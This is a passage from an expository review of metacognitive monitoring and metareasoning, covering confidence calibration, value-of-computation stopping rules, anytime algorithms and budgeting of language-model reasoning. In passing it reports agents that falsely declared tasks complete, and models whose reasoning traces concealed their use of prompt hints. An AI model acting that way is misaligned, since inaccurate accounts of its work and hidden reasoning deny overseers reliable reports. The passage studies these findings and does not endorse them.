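# Metacognitive monitoring: what a system must know about its own reasoning and learning to control them

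## Monitoring and control: the basic terms and the decisions at stake

Metacognitive monitoring is the gathering of information about one's own thinking or learning in order to control it. A student does this when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it, as does a chess player who sees that ten more minutes on a position won't help, and moves. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1970s under the name metacognition. In the late 1980s, computer scientists took up the closely related problem of how a program with limited time should decide to use it, which they called metareasoning. Interest in the subject has revived with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, because these models now work through long problems step by step, which is costly. According to Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*,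 researchers have applied the word "metacognition" to language models since about 2023 without agreeing on what it means.

Any system that reasons with limited resources must make decisions about the reasoning itself, such as when to stop and whether to try again. To make them well, it needs information about how the reasoning is going. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how much information a system needs and what kind. Some think a couple of numbers are enough, while others want a record of every step.

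### Two levels and two flows of information

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising a word or solving an equation, and the meta-level monitors and controls the object level. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta-level's picture of it. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or ends an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

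Nelson and Narens hold that the meta-level must contain a model of the object level, because a controller cannot steer a changing process towards a goal without a model of it. The object level has no model of the meta-level. By contrast, two department heads who discuss their departments inform each other equally, so neither is "meta" to the other. A spy who sees everything but can change nothing has monitoring without control. Control can also occur without monitoring, because giving an order does not reveal whether it worked.

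Nelson and Narens's main example is a student preparing for an exam. Before studying, the student judges which items will be easy to learn. During or after study, he judges whether he will later recall the items he can recall now (a judgment of learning) and whether he nonetheless knows the items he can't recall (a feeling-of-knowing judgment). These judgments help determine how long he studies each item and when he stops searching his memory. The three kinds of judgment correlate only weakly with one another, so a single number may not serve every decision. Nelson and Narens infer that each kind may reflect a somewhat different aspect of memory.

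### Cox and Raja's version for artificial systems

Cox and Raja (2008), in the short manifesto *Metareasoning*, applied the scheme to artificial agents. They added a third level underneath, the ground level, where the agent acts on the world. The agent uses reasoning to choose actions based on what it perceives in the world, and metareasoning to monitor that reasoning and choose what reasoning to do. The most basic decision in this scheme is whether to act now or keep thinking. A planner that always holds a current best plan must weigh the expected benefit of more planning against what it would lose by not acting in the meantime.

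Monitoring, in their account, exists to gather "sufficient information" for such decisions. They don't say how much is sufficient, but they do name three kinds of information that a monitor might collect:

- **Performance data on algorithms.** The system records how well its methods have done in the past and builds a profile of each.
- **Explanations of choices.** The system works out why the object level chose as it did, and how the choice affected results in the world.
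- **Diagnoses of failure.** When reasoning fails at a task, the system traces which parts of the reasoning caused the failure, as the story-understanding program Meta-AQUA did.

A diagnosis requires far more resources than a profile, which can be a small table of numbers. A diagnosis needs both a record of the reasoning and a further process that can interpret it.

The scheme is also very broad, perhaps too broad. *Review of Metareasoning*, a critical notice of the book that grew out of the manifesto, gives the example of chess programs that choose some lines of play to search more deeply. The moves are the ground level, evaluating positions is the object level, and choosing where to search deeper is the meta-level. People don't usually call these programs metareasoners, and the review asks what separates them from the systems in the book. There is probably no difference that separates them.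 Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) propose in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* that tracking some condition of a system counts as metacognitive only if the system can use the result for later evaluation or control. The chess program meets this test, but a confidence score that appears on a screen and affects nothing does not. The two-level scheme therefore doesn't identify a special class of minds or machines, but we can still use it to ask what information any system's control decisions depend on.

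### An agent with too many problems and too little time

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests how language models plan their work on a set of hard problems under a limited budget. Each model first tackled every problem separately, while the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and measured its effort in tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. The model then received a pool of about thirty problems and a budget of half the recorded token total. Before starting, it had to commit to a plan that specified which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. Such a plan requires four judgments: whether the model can solve each problem, how many tokens each attempt will take, which problems to attempt, and in what order.

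The score places a plan between two reference points:

efficiency = (value of plan − value of random order) / (value of perfect plan − value of random order)

A plan scores 0 if it does no better than a random order and 1 if it matches a planner that knew every outcome and token count beforehand. Across 20 models in 30 configurations, the mean score was 0.10 when the token allotments were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding, so that a problem earned credit only if its allotment covered its recorded token use. The negative score looks worse than it is, because the random orders used actual token counts in both cases and never had to forecast them. But the drop does show a gap in what the models knew about their own token use. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's selection and order but replaced the model's forecasts with an equal share of the budget for every chosen problem, this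 change alone recovered 57% of the difference.

Once the agent is at work, more decisions come up, and they don't all need the same information.

An agent that has worked on a problem for a while and has an answer it half trusts must decide whether to **stop or continue**. The decision depends on the value of computation, which is the improvement that further work would bring minus what is given up by doing that work. Because the problems share one budget, what is given up includes any progress the agent could have made on other problems in the same time. Low confidence alone is not a reason to continue, since a problem the agent can't solve will look unpromising however long it works.

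In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show what happens without that comparison. They gave seven models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families exams of five to twenty questions, with stated point values and a single token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and the point values had almost no effect on effort. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when given up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, so the true waste may be smaller. The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this effect weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the models reacting to difficulty after starting a question rather than forecasting it.

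To stop at the right time, a system must also know whether the work is done, which isn't trivial. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed they were not.

**Retry or switch method.** Suppose the agent suspects its answer is wrong. Running the same method again will probably fix an arithmetic slip, but it will fail in the same way if the method doesn't suit the problem. A confidence figure can be equally low in both cases, so the agent needs some evidence about the source of the error, or at least a record of how well each method has worked on similar problems.

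A system needs to know less about its own reasoning if it only decides how many attempts to make. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a controller that makes this decision using the model's feeling-of-knowing and judgment-of-learning scores, terms that Nelson and Narens also use. Depending on the scores, the controller accepts the first solution, has the model retry once, or uses the full budget and combines the attempts.

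**Abstain or ask.** The agent may leave a problem blank or pass it to a person. It needs to know the probability that its answer is right and the penalty for a wrong one to decide whether to abstain. When deciding whether to ask, it also needs to know the price of help and whether the helper is likely to do better. Some questions have no answer, and the agent has to recognise that no amount of work will help. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed unanswerable science questions into the pools of questions and checked whether models left them out of their plans. Ten models left out an average of 26% of these questions in standard mode and 47% when they could reason at length first.

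**Choose what to practise.** After the exam, the agent has a free week to improve. Some of the problems it fails most often may be out of reach for now, and it has little left to learn from the ones it already solves. To choose well, it needs to know how fast its success on each kind of problem is changing (learning progress), which a single round of scores can't show, however accurate the scores are.

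### Calibration and discrimination

Several of these decisions depend on a confidence signal, which is any quantity, stated or internal, that estimates how likely the system's answer is to be right. Such a signal can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination, which psychologists usually call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

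If an agent gets seven of ten answers right and reports 70% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports can't help identify the three mistakes. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the reverse case, in which someone reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. These reports identify every mistake but are badly calibrated, because all the answers given 99% confidence are wrong.

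Each property has a standard measure. For calibration it is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

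Zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence reported on the ten answers | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
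| 70% on all ten | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% on the seven right, 99% on the three wrong | 99.7% | 0.30 | 1 |
| 90% on five (three of them right), 50% on five (four of them right) | 70% | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the bottom row, average confidence equals overall accuracy, but the agent is overconfident on one half of the answers and underconfident on the other. Its confidence also tends to be slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Putting all ten answers into one bin would give an ECE of 0 and hide these problems.

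Real models show the same split between average and individual cases. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that large models are reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, but that their stated confidence is a poor guide to individual answers. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 leading models on 524 items and found three profiles, which he labels blanket confidence, blanket withdrawal and selective sensitivity. Only the selective profile is much use for choosing between problems. The more accurate models also tended to rank lower on sensitivity, so picking the most accurate model does not ensure good self-monitoring.

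To see how much each property matters to a decision, suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and a blank scores nothing. The agent should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. If it answers all ten questions, it gets seven right and three wrong, and scores 7 − 9 = −2. With the flat 70% signal, it leaves every question blank and scores 0, a modest gain. With the 100%/99% signal, taken at face value, it answers every question and again scores −2. But if it can learn from past problems with known answers that it is wrong whenever it reports 99%, it answers seven questions, leaves three blank, and scores 7.

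So past results can be used to correct poor calibration but not a lack of discrimination, because relabelling ten identical numbers can't split them into two groups. The controller in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* requires signals that discriminate and that can be calibrated with a small set of example problems. The main end-to-end evaluation used Sonnet 4.6, which had the strongest signals of the models examined, and the same controller may do much less for a model with weaker ones.

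The control decisions differ in which of the two properties they need. Discrimination is enough when the agent only has to rank things, for instance to pick which answers to recheck first. Calibration is enough for decisions about the whole batch, such as how many hours of human checking to set aside. Abstaining, asking for help, and stopping once an answer is good enough to hand in need both, because each compares a probability with a fixed threshold. Choosing between a retry and a new method depends on the cause of an error, and choosing what to practise depends on change over time, neither of which the two properties cover.

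Servajean and Servajean point out that AUROC can mislead when people compare models, because a system with stronger evidence about a task will tend to separate its right and wrong answers better, even if it is no better at judging itself. They instead recommend a ratio from psychology, meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well the system tells the two possible answers apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information available for the choice, and a lower value means that some of it was lost. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three two-choice tasks, though sometimes not by much. The ratio is better for measuring how well a model judges itself, but AUROC seems fine for an agent deciding which of its own answers to recheck, since separating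 right answers from wrong ones helps there whatever makes it possible.

### Why monitoring is hard in principle

Monitoring uses resources. An agent that stopped every minute to re-estimate its chances on all thirty problems would finish fewer of them. Cox and Raja warn that meta-level control can interfere with performance at the ground level, so a designer has to identify where it is worthwhile. The TRIAGE test doesn't count the tokens used to write the plan against the budget, so its scores measure how good the plans are, but not whether planning was worth the tokens. Deciding whether to monitor also requires information, which threatens a regress. In practice, a designer has to end the regress somewhere with a fixed rule.

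Monitoring can also be inaccurate. Nelson and Narens treat people as "imperfect measuring devices" of their own minds, and they recommend studying introspection as an optics specialist studies a telescope, to learn both what it gets right and how it distorts. In one of their experiments, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on the coming test, and they then recalled 49%. One likely cause of such errors is that people judge an item while it is still in short-term memory and mistake easy recall for lasting knowledge. Early results suggested that a short delay before the judgment makes it more accurate.

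Language models have their own distortions. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than three quarters of the ratings fell on just three values, so the ratings gave very little detail. A flawed signal may still be useful, but its flaws will affect the behaviour of a system that relies on it.

Some processing leaves no readable record. A language model computes each token from a very large set of internal numbers, its activations, but outputs only the token. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which models learned from examples to report on their own activations. The models often did better than chance, but the patterns they could report or control covered only a small part of their activations. Written reasoning doesn't provide the missing record. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a study in which researchers put hints about the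 answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. People behave similarly. In classic experiments, they gave confident reasons for choices that something else had caused. There is a separate dispute over whether a model nonetheless has privileged access to its own states, which an outside observer with the same evidence would lack.

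Given these limits, researchers have defended four views of what a system should gather. Decision theorists would record only the few numbers that could change the next decision, such as the expected gain from another minute of work. Others want a full trace of the reasoning, because they think a system can't learn the right lesson from a failure until it can explain it. A third, less demanding proposal is to have the system form expectations about how things should go and look closer only when the results violate them. Others would rely on the system's own confidence, assuming that the process that produces an answer also produces a usable signal of whether the answer is right.

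## The decision-theoretic view: record only what could change the next decision

Decision theorists hold that information about a system's own reasoning is worth the time or tokens it takes to gather only if it changes what the system does next. Suppose the agent with thirty problems has one minute left and a half-finished proof that needs at least twenty minutes. It would hand in a blank for that problem whatever it learned about why the proof stalled, so it does better to use the minute to recheck the arithmetic in another answer. If knowing why the proof stalled would help with a later problem, that knowledge has some value, which depends on how much it would improve the later decision.

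A system can judge whether to record a piece of information by its value, which is the expected value of the best choice after seeing it minus the expected value of the best choice without it. If no possible result would change the choice, the information's value is zero.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that shows how strict the test is. An agent must pick one of three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and the third has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of the first or the second, but each inspection subtracts 0.2 from its total. If the third option is very bad, the agent would pick the second, which is worth 1 on average. Inspecting the second is then useless, because even its low value of 0.25 beats the first option's average of 0. Inspecting the first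 adds 0.25 on average before the deduction, because half the time it beats the second option's average by 0.5.

Now let the third option be worth 0.9. If the second turns out to be worth only 0.25, the agent will switch to the third and gain 0.65, so inspecting the second is now worth 0.325, even though nothing about the second option has changed. Hay and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always pick the right computation by scoring each option separately. An agent that records how unsure it is about each answer therefore also needs to know what it would do instead.

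The idea is older than most work on metacognition. Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 of finding the best decision "net of computational costs". According to Hay and colleagues, James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed using the value of information to select computations in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess.

### The value of one more step

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes the one-step version in roughly this way:

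value of computation = E[V(next state)] − V(current state) − cost of the step

V is the expected utility of stopping in a state and giving the best answer available there, and E is the average over the states the step might lead to. If the result is positive, the system should take the step. The formula doesn't include difficulty, so the system may have reason to continue on a hard problem if the next step is promising, or to stop on an easy one if there is nothing left to gain.

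The formula assumes that the system will act immediately after the step, but a step may be useful mainly because it makes later steps possible. Hay and colleagues account for this with a meta-level Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Here the state is the set of results of the agent's computations so far, and the actions are to run another computation or to stop. Each computation reduces the total reward by c, and stopping yields the expected value of the option that then looks best. The value of a policy is therefore the expected value of the final choice minus c times the expected number of computations.

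The one-step estimate can go badly wrong in this model. Suppose the agent knows that one method succeeds 70% of the time, and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a second method. Each simulation of the second method reduces utility by 0.001. One success would raise its estimated success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 70%, so a single simulation can't change the choice and its one-step value is −0.001. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, would raise the estimate to 3/4. If the agent runs a second simulation only after a success, it gains 0.05 a third of the time and runs 1.5 simulations on average, for a net gain of about 0.015 that the one-step estimate misses.

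Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early, because the optimal policy computes whenever the rule recommends computing. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop in the current state and in every state that could follow it. Finally, they show that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example with two methods, the agent never runs more than 207 simulations.

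In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald show that their single-step assumption is "untenable in general". Yet their program for the board game Othello, which used the assumption to choose where to search, soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search while examining far fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the improvement came from better choices about what to compute.

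### Performance profiles and the decision to stop

Many algorithms, called anytime algorithms, improve an answer gradually and can return the best one so far at any moment. A performance profile for such an algorithm is a table, built from many past runs, of how likely each level of answer quality is after each amount of running time.

A designer who has a profile and a utility U(q, t) for an answer of quality q at time t can choose the best running time in advance. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, Zilberstein (1994) calls this passive monitoring and notes that it can be optimal if everything is predictable. When the algorithm or its surroundings behave unpredictably, the system does better by monitoring the run and adjusting.

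Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, worked out how to do this without the one-step assumption. Their dynamic performance profile contains the probability Pr(q′ | q, Δt) of reaching quality q′ if the algorithm runs for a further time Δt from quality q. The value of being at quality q at time t is then the larger of two quantities:

- **Stop:** U(q, t)
- **Continue:** the sum, over every quality q′, of Pr(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt)

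V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it backwards from the last time step, a method called dynamic programming. The only option at the last step is to stop, which gives V for that step. Those values give V for the step before, and so on back to the start. With m quality levels and n time steps, the work grows in proportion to m² × n, and the designer does it once, before the system runs. The result is a table that lists "stop" or "continue" for each quality and time. While running, the system looks up its decision using only the current quality and time, so it doesn't need a record of how it reached that quality.

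Hansen and Zilberstein also show that the simpler one-step rule is optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time and if the one-step value, once it has fallen to zero or below, can never become positive again. The second condition holds when improvements shrink as quality rises and each further minute of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. It fails for an algorithm that makes no progress for several minutes and then improves sharply, as does one method they cite for probabilistic inference.

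The equation assumes that the system can check the current quality without losing time, but often it must interrupt its work to check. *Decentralized Decision Making with Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2010) explains how Hansen and Zilberstein extend the policy to account for this. At each check, the system chooses how much longer to run and whether to check again after that time or stop without checking.

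### A worked example

In this example, an algorithm has quality levels 0 to 3. Each level adds 10 points and each minute subtracts 1. In any minute, the chance of rising one level is 0.6 from level 0, 0.3 from level 1 and 0.05 from level 2.

Suppose first that checks are free. Rising from level 2 to level 3 takes 1/0.05 = 20 minutes on average, so the agent would lose 20 to gain 10 and should stop at level 2. Rising from level 1 takes 3.3 minutes on average and rising from level 0 takes 1.7, and both are worth it. The best policy is therefore to continue until level 2, which takes 5 minutes on average and yields 20 − 5 = 15. The one-step rule gives the same policy, because the one-step values are 5 at level 0, 2 at level 1 and −0.5 at level 2.

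Without checks, the agent must fix a stopping time in advance. The best choice is 7 minutes. The expected level is then about 1.95, so the yield is 19.5 − 7, or about 12.5. The agent loses 2.5 because runs vary. About 38% of runs reach level 2 within three minutes and gain little from the other four, while 16% are still below level 2 after seven.

If the agent checks every minute, it makes 5 checks on average. At a price of c per check the yield is 15 − 5c, which beats 12.5 as long as a check costs less than about 0.49. But the agent can also check less often:

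| Policy | Free checks | Checks cost 0.5 | Checks cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 7 minutes, never check | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Check every minute, stop at level 2 | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Check at the best times | 15 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per check, the best policy is to check after 4 minutes and then every 2 minutes while the answer stays at level 1. Well-timed checks are worthwhile up to a penalty of about 1.14, more than twice the limit for checking every minute. So if checking doesn't seem worthwhile, spacing out the checks may make it so.

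### When the system cannot see how good its answer is

So far the agent could always measure the quality of its answer by spending time on a check. Hansen and Zilberstein acknowledge that this is often impossible. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a program looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It can easily measure the length of its current route, but a good measure of quality compares that route with the shortest one, which the program finds only by solving the problem. The meaning of quality also varies between algorithms. Zilberstein distinguishes the certainty that a result is correct, its closeness to the exact answer and its level of detail.

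The usual response is to estimate quality from something the system can observe. In the traveling salesman problem, a program can quickly compute a lower bound on route length and compare the current route with it. More generally, a designer can record how often each observable feature occurs with each quality level, then replace the known quality in the stop-or-continue equation with a probability for every level, which makes the calculation longer but doesn't change its logic.

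This works only if the estimates are good. Suppose that in the example with free checks, a check mistakenly reports level 2 for 20% of answers that are at level 1. An agent that trusts every report will sometimes stop too early, and its expected yield drops from 15 to about 12.0, below the 12.5 it would get by never checking. An agent that knew the error rate would do at least as well as one that ignored the checks, but to learn that rate it would need records of past reports and the true quality of the answers. So even if a system records only what could change its next decision, it needs calibration data as well as a signal.

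### Predicting progress during the run

*Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) describes three practical drawbacks of profiles. Building a profile often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, which may take days or weeks and may be infeasible for the hardest ones. Any change to the algorithm means rebuilding the profile. And because a profile averages over the problems used to build it, it may be a poor guide to a new one.

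Their alternative uses no data from past problems. About every tenth of a second, the system adds the current quality to a history of this run, fits a diminishing-returns curve to that history, and extends the curve to project future quality. A short-sighted version continues while the next projected point has a higher utility than stopping now, and a longer-sighted version continues while any later projected point does.

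Svegliato and colleagues compared both versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's methods on three standard optimisation problems and on path planning for a mobile robot, generally with 50 instances of each problem. These are the results for the longer-sighted versions:

| Test | Prediction during the run | Profile built beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, five sizes (utility lost) | 1.1–1.6% | 1.8–3.7% |
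| Job scheduling, two sizes (utility) | 119.2, 102.6 | 115.6, 95.6 |
| Assigning facilities to sites, two sizes (utility) | 165.6, 164.8 | 162.8, 162.8 |
| Robot paths, one office and two mines (utility) | 88.4, 87.9, 86.7 | 79.1, 56.0, 70.8 |

Looking further ahead mattered even more on the traveling salesman problem. The short-sighted version of the new method lost 14% to 37% of the utility because it stopped whenever progress paused. On the robot maps, where progress was smoother, the short-sighted version did almost as well as the one that looked further ahead.

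The new method could beat one that Hansen and Zilberstein had proved optimal because their proof assumes that the profile is exactly right. Svegliato and colleagues explain that real profiles lump times and qualities into a few bins, come from a guessed distribution of problems, and depend on the computer that produced them. The profiles did worst on the robot maps, which varied most from one instance to another.

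These results answer much of the objection about unfamiliar problems, but only for algorithms whose progress is visible and fairly smooth. Fitting the curve requires a quality reading at every step, so the method would fail on a proof attempt that looks worthless until the last line. The curve also gives no probabilities, so the system can't use it to work out whether the next check is worth making.

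### Applying it to language-model reasoning

With reasoning models, stopping too late is expensive. *The Reasoning Tax*, a 2026 analysis of inference costs, found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens, and that raising the effort setting often brought only small gains in accuracy. Several recent systems, including the controller *MetaCtrl* (2026), therefore treat further reasoning as worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

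The simplest case is a model that can draw many complete answers and have a scoring program rate each one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer as a box that contains an unknown reward, and opening a box subtracts c from the payoff. If the distribution of rewards is known, the optimal rule is to stop once the best reward so far reaches a threshold τ. The threshold is set so that a new reward exceeds it by c on average, counting shortfalls as zero. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.02, then τ is 0.8, and the model draws five answers on average. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) summarises a finding by Hammar and colleagues (2026) that a model revising its own answer also needs only a threshold that doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. The controller has very little to record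 in either case. But it relies on the scoring program, and a program that rates wrong answers highly causes the same trouble as the faulty checks in the worked example.

Within a single chain of reasoning there is usually no such score. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) got around this by computing the value of reasoning during training, when the right answer is available. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, give their reward formula:

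reward = log P(right answer, with the reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × number of tokens

Suppose γ is 0.001. Raising the chance of a right answer from 20% to 80% is then worth up to about 1,390 tokens of reasoning, while raising it from 90% to 95% is worth only about 54. Models trained on this reward wrote shorter chains of reasoning for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. A deployed model can't compute the formula, because it doesn't have the right answer. Training therefore has to produce a policy that estimates from the problem itself how much reasoning is likely to be worthwhile.

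A system can also estimate during the run whether its answer is ready. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a harder science test, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% and used half the tokens. But the thresholds differ, and someone has to choose one for each new kind of problem.

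*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) shows that the computation used to decide when to stop can cancel the savings from stopping early. One stopping rule asked the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 points in its reasoning. When the comparison ignored the computation used by these checks, the rule saved 25.2% of tokens on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 13.7% for a fixed budget. When it counted the tokens reread at each check, at a quarter of their full weight, every acceptable setting of the rule used more computation than letting the model finish. A weaker rule that read the model's internal state and asked for an answer only once, when it stopped, still saved 9.5%, against 7.1% for the fixed budget. On a second test, though, the fixed budget did better than the weaker rule.

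Researchers have also asked whether models already act as if they weigh the value of further reasoning. Wang compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. Both spent longer on puzzles that people found hard. But on any given puzzle, people spent longer on attempts that succeeded, while models spent longer on attempts that failed. The models' failed attempts also contained more hedging than successful ones of the same length. One explanation is that the models kept treating further search as promising when it no longer was.

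A long attempt that failed may still have been reasonable at the time, and each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data can't reveal any single model's stopping rule. On a third task, which tested relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups when Wang analysed the groups separately. Wang proposes a more conclusive experiment, which would randomly assign token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and measure how accuracy changes with the budget. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning continues to grow, the extra tokens are wasted. The experiment would also produce a performance profile for the model.

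When several problems share a budget, the agent must also decide how to divide it. Zilberstein solved a small case with two algorithms whose quality rises as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of improvement, and whose qualities add up. Total quality is highest when the last moment spent on each algorithm brings the same gain. With λ of 1 and 0.25 per minute and four minutes in total, the fast algorithm gets 1.9 minutes and the slow one 2.1, though an even split would have done nearly as well.

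Language models don't do this unaided. The models that Fan and colleagues tested largely ignored point values, and when told to plan their budget, they spread their effort over more questions without directing it to the valuable ones. Training seems to help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) first taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and decide whether to attempt it, then used reinforcement learning to reward good results under a strict budget shared across problems. Scores improved in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. The largest gain was 417% over the strongest baseline built on the same model, though this may partly reflect a low starting score. The models had to take the problems in a fixed order, so they learned when to skip a problem but not which to do first.

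### The regress, and policies computed in advance

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent would apparently have to estimate the value of that one first, and so on. Exact estimates can also take a great deal of computation. Carlin and Zilberstein study several agents that work on parts of one problem, where each agent sees only its own progress. They prove that finding the best joint stopping policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, even when each agent can check its own progress without penalty.

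Hansen and Zilberstein's table is one of the fixed rules that end the regress in practice. The demanding reasoning about reasoning happens once, in advance, and the computation it takes is spread over many later runs. At run time the agent only looks up an entry, which takes so little computation that it would gain nothing by first asking whether to do it. This gives up the guarantee that the agent has used its total effort optimally, since nobody has proved that building the table was worth the effort. But no agent could have that guarantee, so in practice it matters only whether the rule saves more effort than it takes.

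A system can also learn the rule. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, studied a task that earns 100 points if finished on time, loses 1 point per time step, and advances one unit with probability 0.5 at each step. A unit takes two steps on average, so a task of 50 units or more isn't worth starting. They used dynamic programming to compute the exact rule for when to abandon a task. They then had a program learn the rule from experience, without being given the probabilities, by adjusting its estimate of each state's value towards the value of the state that followed. The learned values were nearly the same as those from dynamic programming.

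They also noticed that the program learns about a state only if it continues from there. If it becomes too cautious and abandons tasks that it could have finished, it never learns that it could have finished them. It must therefore sometimes continue even when continuing looks like a mistake. A language model that has learned to give up early on a type of problem could have the same problem.

For harder cases, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, developed a compromise between the one-step estimate and the full calculation. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the true value of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. Both limits are fairly easy to compute, so their system learns from practice how to combine them. It came close to optimal on three test problems. In an emergency-management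 scenario, it was still useful when they counted the time it spent on metareasoning against it, which is probably the most direct answer to the regress.

A policy trained on one kind of task may be wrong about an unfamiliar one. Predicting from the current run, as Svegliato and colleagues do, helps when progress is visible. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives a stop-or-continue equation for language models and argues that the decision must depend on the current state of the reasoning, since the value of another step varies from run to run. That seems right, but describing the state is then the difficult part, because the description has to contain whatever predicts further progress.

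An agent needs only a few numbers to decide whether to stop or continue, but it needs more to choose between a retry and a new method. Suppose an answer worth ten points is wrong, and a careless slip and an unsuitable method are equally likely causes. A retry succeeds 80% of the time after a slip and never after an unsuitable method, while a new method succeeds 60% of the time in either case. Without knowing the cause, the agent should switch methods, for a 60% chance of success. If it knew the cause, it would retry after a slip and switch otherwise, for an average of 70%. A diagnosis is therefore worth one point, or one minute at the rate used above. The decision-theoretic view can treat diagnosis as another computation whose benefit is weighed against the time it takes. But the agent can calculate that benefit only if it already knows how often each cause occurs and how well each remedy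 works for it, and a table of qualities and times contains neither.

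## The explanatory view: keep a trace of the reasoning and diagnose its failures

An agent can't tell from a low confidence score whether to retry or switch methods, and the score is even less help in preventing the same failure next time. After submitting a wrong proof, for example, the agent has to correct its belief if it was wrong about a theorem, but change how it searches its memory if it knew the right theorem and didn't think of it. Defenders of the explanatory view conclude that a system should store a reasoning trace, a record of its steps, choices and reasons, and use it to find the cause of a failure.

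*Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (Cox, 1996) compares diagnosing faulty reasoning to repairing a lawn mower. If the mower pulls to one side because a wheel is loose, the owner can see the fault. If it makes a noise and cuts the grass badly, the owner has to infer the fault from those symptoms. Reasoning is harder to repair because the chain of events is longer and usually only the conclusion is visible. Sound reasoning can also reach a wrong conclusion from a false belief, just as a working mower can cut badly because of the person pushing it.

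Reasoning can be faulty even when it produces a good result. *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning* (Fox, 1995) describes a student who spends ten minutes on a five-minute quiz problem before she notices a shortcut. She decides to compare several approaches in future before committing to one. Her first approach might have produced the right answer, so she would not have learned this from her marks alone.

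### How Meta-AQUA learns from one mistake

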